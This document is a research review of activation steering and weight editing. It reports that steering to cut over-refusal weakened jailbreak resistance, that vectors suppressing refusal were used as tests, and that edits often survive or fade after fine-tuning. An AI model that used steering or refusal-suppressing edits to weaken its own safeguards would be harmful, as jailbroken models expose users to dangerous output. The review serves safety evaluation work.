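A change to a model can be robust in two ways. The model's other safeguards and behaviours can stay intact while the change is on, even when users phrase requests unusually or try to trick the model. The change can also survive further training. Suppose a company steers a model towards shorter answers. It wants the model to still refuse dangerous requests, and to keep its answers short if a customer later fine-tunes it.

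*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work reviewed in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can do the same. These findings come from separate experiments, so they can't show which method does more harm. Cao and colleagues measured both and found that steering did more harm, but they didn't adjust the two methods to produce the same amount of the intended effect.

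### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering can change one behaviour without disturbing closely related ones. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that related behaviour stays the same on ordinary inputs.
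- Robust specificity means that related behaviour also stays the same on unusual or hostile inputs.

The paper reviews 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity and two included at least a partial test of control specificity, but none tested robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four models. Their main task was to reduce over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered model should answer more of these requests but still refuse harmful ones, even when they come with a jailbreak prompt. The training data included proper refusals of harmful requests to make the vectors less likely to weaken such refusals.

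These are the results, in percent, before and after steering with difference-in-means vectors. Safety is based on scores from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
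| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety on plain harmful requests changed little, but safety against jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One method makes its vector perpendicular to the model's direction for genuine refusal. It reduced safety by at most three points on plain harmful requests, but still reduced it by 9 to 25 points with jailbreaks.

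Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the Qwen model's activations. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and the activations for disguised requests were close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised ones. Adding known jailbreaks to the tuning data might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

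The evidence that general abilities survived is weaker than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B lost seven MMLU points, which the paper counts as too small a drop to be statistically significant with 500 questions. The loss was unmistakable in one case, where a trained vector cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points and raised the perplexity of its text from about 4 to 16.

In the second task, the models had to answer from a supplied document rather than from memory when the two disagreed. For example, if a document names a company's new chief executive, the model should give that name. If the document is irrelevant or there is none, it should answer from memory. Steering made the models follow relevant documents more often and left their answers from memory largely intact, but it also made them more likely to answer wrongly when given irrelevant or misleading text.

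Goyal and Daumé didn't test fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned to refuse less might become just as vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their results are therefore evidence against treating steering as safe by default, but not evidence that fine-tuning is safer.

### Side effects that reasoning tests miss

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviour. Their benchmark, which appeared at ICML 2026, groups 18 datasets into nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some vectors reduced bias or hallucination, and others suppressed refusal, as a test of how easily that safeguard fails.

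They call unintended change in other areas entanglement. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y_d'$ is the steered one, then for $n$ datasets outside the target area

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

If three scores change by 12, −3 and 0 points, the entanglement is $\sqrt{(144 + 9 + 0)/3}$, or about 7.1, whereas the plain average is 3. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes an improvement count as much as a loss of the same size.

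Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area was the target. Their entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed almost all of the side effects.

Some of the changes were hard to anticipate. Vectors against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right on one model and up to 28% to the left on another. On Llama, steering against one kind of hallucination partly jailbroke the model and made it more openly biased. Suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse but didn't consistently make models more toxic. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition, the overlap of concepts in the activations, as a possible cause, but they haven't tested this.

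These results come from fairly cautious steering, because Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without that filter, steering often had a larger effect on the target behavior, but entanglement often more than doubled. A gate that applied steering only to relevant prompts gave a better trade-off for refusal and hallucination. It did worse for bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the gate applied steering too often.

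Fine-tuning has similar side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that SFT on data unrelated to safety can make models more toxic or less fair, and that RLHF can increase sycophancy and political bias. They tested only steering, so we can't tell from their experiments which method has larger side effects.

### Forecasting side effects

A developer who tests every vector on 18 datasets uses a lot of compute and may still miss the behaviour that changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* whether side effects can be predicted without steering the model. To find out, they first had to measure many side effects.

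They defined 67 behaviours, ranging from concision and thoroughness to detecting harmful intent, and built a difference-in-means vector for each. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with the vectors that worked, which numbered 47 to 52 depending on the model. They applied each one at five strengths on 96 prompts, and an AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. In the resulting matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how steering behaviour $i$ changes behaviour $j$. For example, if raising the concision vector from its lowest to its highest strength lowers the thoroughness score from 3.0 to 2.6, the side effect is −0.4.

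Between 33% and 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour, showed a statistically significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. These figures cover the whole range of steering strengths that left the text intact, so a moderate setting would usually change scores less.

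Many of these side effects are expected changes in style rather than damage, such as less explanation from a model steered to be concise. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. But about half of the significant effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, and differences in response length explained at most 19% of the effects.

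Comparing the directions of two steering vectors is a common but unreliable way to predict side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two traits is steered, and cosine similarity can't capture this because it is symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects on each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

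The same problem affects a popular safety check, which treats a steering vector as safe if it overlaps little with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes safety losses to this overlap, but Ong and colleagues found that vectors more similar to the refusal direction weren't associated with larger effects on refusal. A vector that looks unrelated to safety can also weaken it. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for conciseness made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more vulnerable to attacks. A rank-one correction to the vector reduced this vulnerability and kept the intended effect, so some of the harm may be avoidable even when it is hard to foresee.

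Ong and colleagues' own forecast takes account of what the layers do to a vector after it enters the model. They recorded activations from ordinary, unsteered text and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations four to five layers later. They also trained a linear probe $r_j$ to recognize each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

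For example, let $v_i = (1, 0)$ and $r_j = (0, 1)$. These vectors are at right angles, so comparing them directly predicts no effect. But if the intervening layers turn $v_i$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$, the predicted effect is 0.8.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The full forecasts were much less accurate, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 between predicted and measured effects. Measurements repeated on different prompts had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so noise isn't the main limit on forecast accuracy. The method was also poor at identifying which behaviours would change most.

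These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests. They also depend on the AI judge. Its scores closely matched those from a second AI model, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

### Brevity written into the weights

Developers can build steering into a model's weights before releasing it. In Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the authors did this to five models and then trained all the weights further. To make answers shorter, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

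$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

Here $d$ is a direction of length 1 associated with brevity, and $a$ is the strength. The change multiplies the component of a matrix's output along $d$ by $1 + a$, so with $a = 0.5$, a component of 4 becomes 6. A fixed steering vector would go into a bias instead.

The researchers then gave each steered model one of two kinds of ordinary training. One was SFT on a general set of instructions and answers, and the other was RLHF on conversations with an assistant. The table gives the average number of tokens in replies to 300 questions that asked for a very brief answer:

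| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The brevity persisted after RLHF in all five models. After SFT, the effect varied by model, which the average doesn't show. The three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, Qwen lost most of the effect, and SOLAR's outputs returned to their original length.

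RLHF alone doesn't explain the short answers, because unsteered models given the same training averaged 95.9 tokens. Glass and colleagues report no comparison with unsteered models for SFT. Their SFT data may have shortened the Llama models' answers by itself, in which case less of the steering effect remained than the table suggests. The results also don't show that RLHF removes less of the steering effect than SFT does, since the two used different data and RLHF ran for fewer steps at a lower learning rate.

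The change to the weights survived almost completely, even where the behaviour didn't. If $E$ is the original edit and $U$ is the change that later training made to the same matrices, the share of the edit that training reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle$ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. Take a model with two weights, and suppose the edit was $(2, 0)$ and later training added $(-0.002, 3)$. Training reversed only $0.004/4$, or 0.1%, of the edit, but the large change to the other weight could still alter the model's behaviour completely.

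In the brevity experiments, SFT reversed an average of about 0.04% of the edit and RLHF about 0.01%. SOLAR's answers returned to their old length with the edit still in place, so training must have counteracted it in some other way, which Glass and colleagues didn't trace. A developer therefore can't confirm by inspecting the weights that a steered behaviour has survived.

How much of an edit's effect survives later training probably depends on whether the new data contradicts the edited behaviour. Glass and colleagues also tested an edit that suppressed refusal. It lost 69% of its effect on average after SFT, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The brevity edit kept 73% of its effect, and few examples in the same data contradicted brevity.

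The study did not include models fine-tuned for brevity. Later training can erode fine-tuned behaviour too, so we don't know whether embedded steering is less durable.

### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Two studies first released in 2025 ask the same question about knowledge editing. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that the model already knew and then fine-tuned it on data from which they had removed text related to those facts. They compared ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, which uses a separate trained network to compute the weight change. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after SFT:

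| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Unedited facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

After SFT, MALMEN's edited facts and the model's unedited facts have similar scores, but the losses happened at different stages. Every edit had succeeded before SFT, so SFT caused the loss of edited facts. Wen and Zhang report that the score on unedited facts had already fallen to about 80% during editing, and that later training lowered it little further.

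Later fine-tuning can erase an edited fact even when the model had given it a high probability. After a ROME edit, the older model GPT-2 XL gave a probability of 99.2% to the false statement that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. After less than two passes through the fine-tuning data, "Apple" was no longer among its three most likely answers. Its top answer was now "Intel", not the original "Microsoft".

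Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. On a question-answering dataset, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of edits by an average of 38%, compared with 29% to 30% for LoRA and its variant DoRA. The losses varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning removed about 5% of the editing success on GPT-J and 74% on Llama 2 7B.

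Fine-tuning usually lowered AlphaEdit's success rate more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by writing new facts along directions that the old ones barely use. Fine-tuning may overwrite those directions because doing so hardly affects the training loss. If so, the feature that limits an edit's side effects also makes the edit fragile. But AlphaEdit often started with a higher success rate. With 1,000 edits on Llama 2, LoRA reduced AlphaEdit's rate from 93.2% to 50.5% and MEMIT's from 51.4% to 46.5%, which left AlphaEdit slightly ahead.

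The two studies reached conflicting results on whether freezing the edited layers during later training helps preserve the edits. On GPT-2 XL, Wen and Zhang found that single edits lasted better when they trained only layers far from the edit. Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, and 98% of them worked after training all layers, compared with 72% after training only the unedited ones. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. The models, editing methods and numbers of edits all differed, so neither result settles whether a developer should freeze the edited layers.

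These retention rates can't be compared directly with the brevity results, because a fact is either right or wrong, while a model can keep part of a change in answer length.

### Steering a model after its weights change

Later training can't erase a vector that a developer adds at run time, because the vector isn't stored in the weights. The developer can also remove the vector or change its strength without changing the weights again, as adjusting an embedded edit would require. Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where the software allows it, for these reasons and because the developer can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning.

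A stored steering vector may not have the same effect after the model is updated. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning still gave some benefit in most cases when researchers moved them to a related model. Fine-tuning can also make steering less precise. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering meant to reduce social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

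A developer who updates a steered model should therefore retest the target behaviour, general ability and resistance to jailbreaks, and may need to choose a new steering strength. If steering depends on a gate, its threshold needs checking too, because the developer set it using the old model's activations. A detachable LoRA adapter needs similar tests when the model beneath it changes. Rebuilding the vector takes little compute, but it is better to reuse the original examples, since SteerScope found that different examples can change the result even when the model stays the same.
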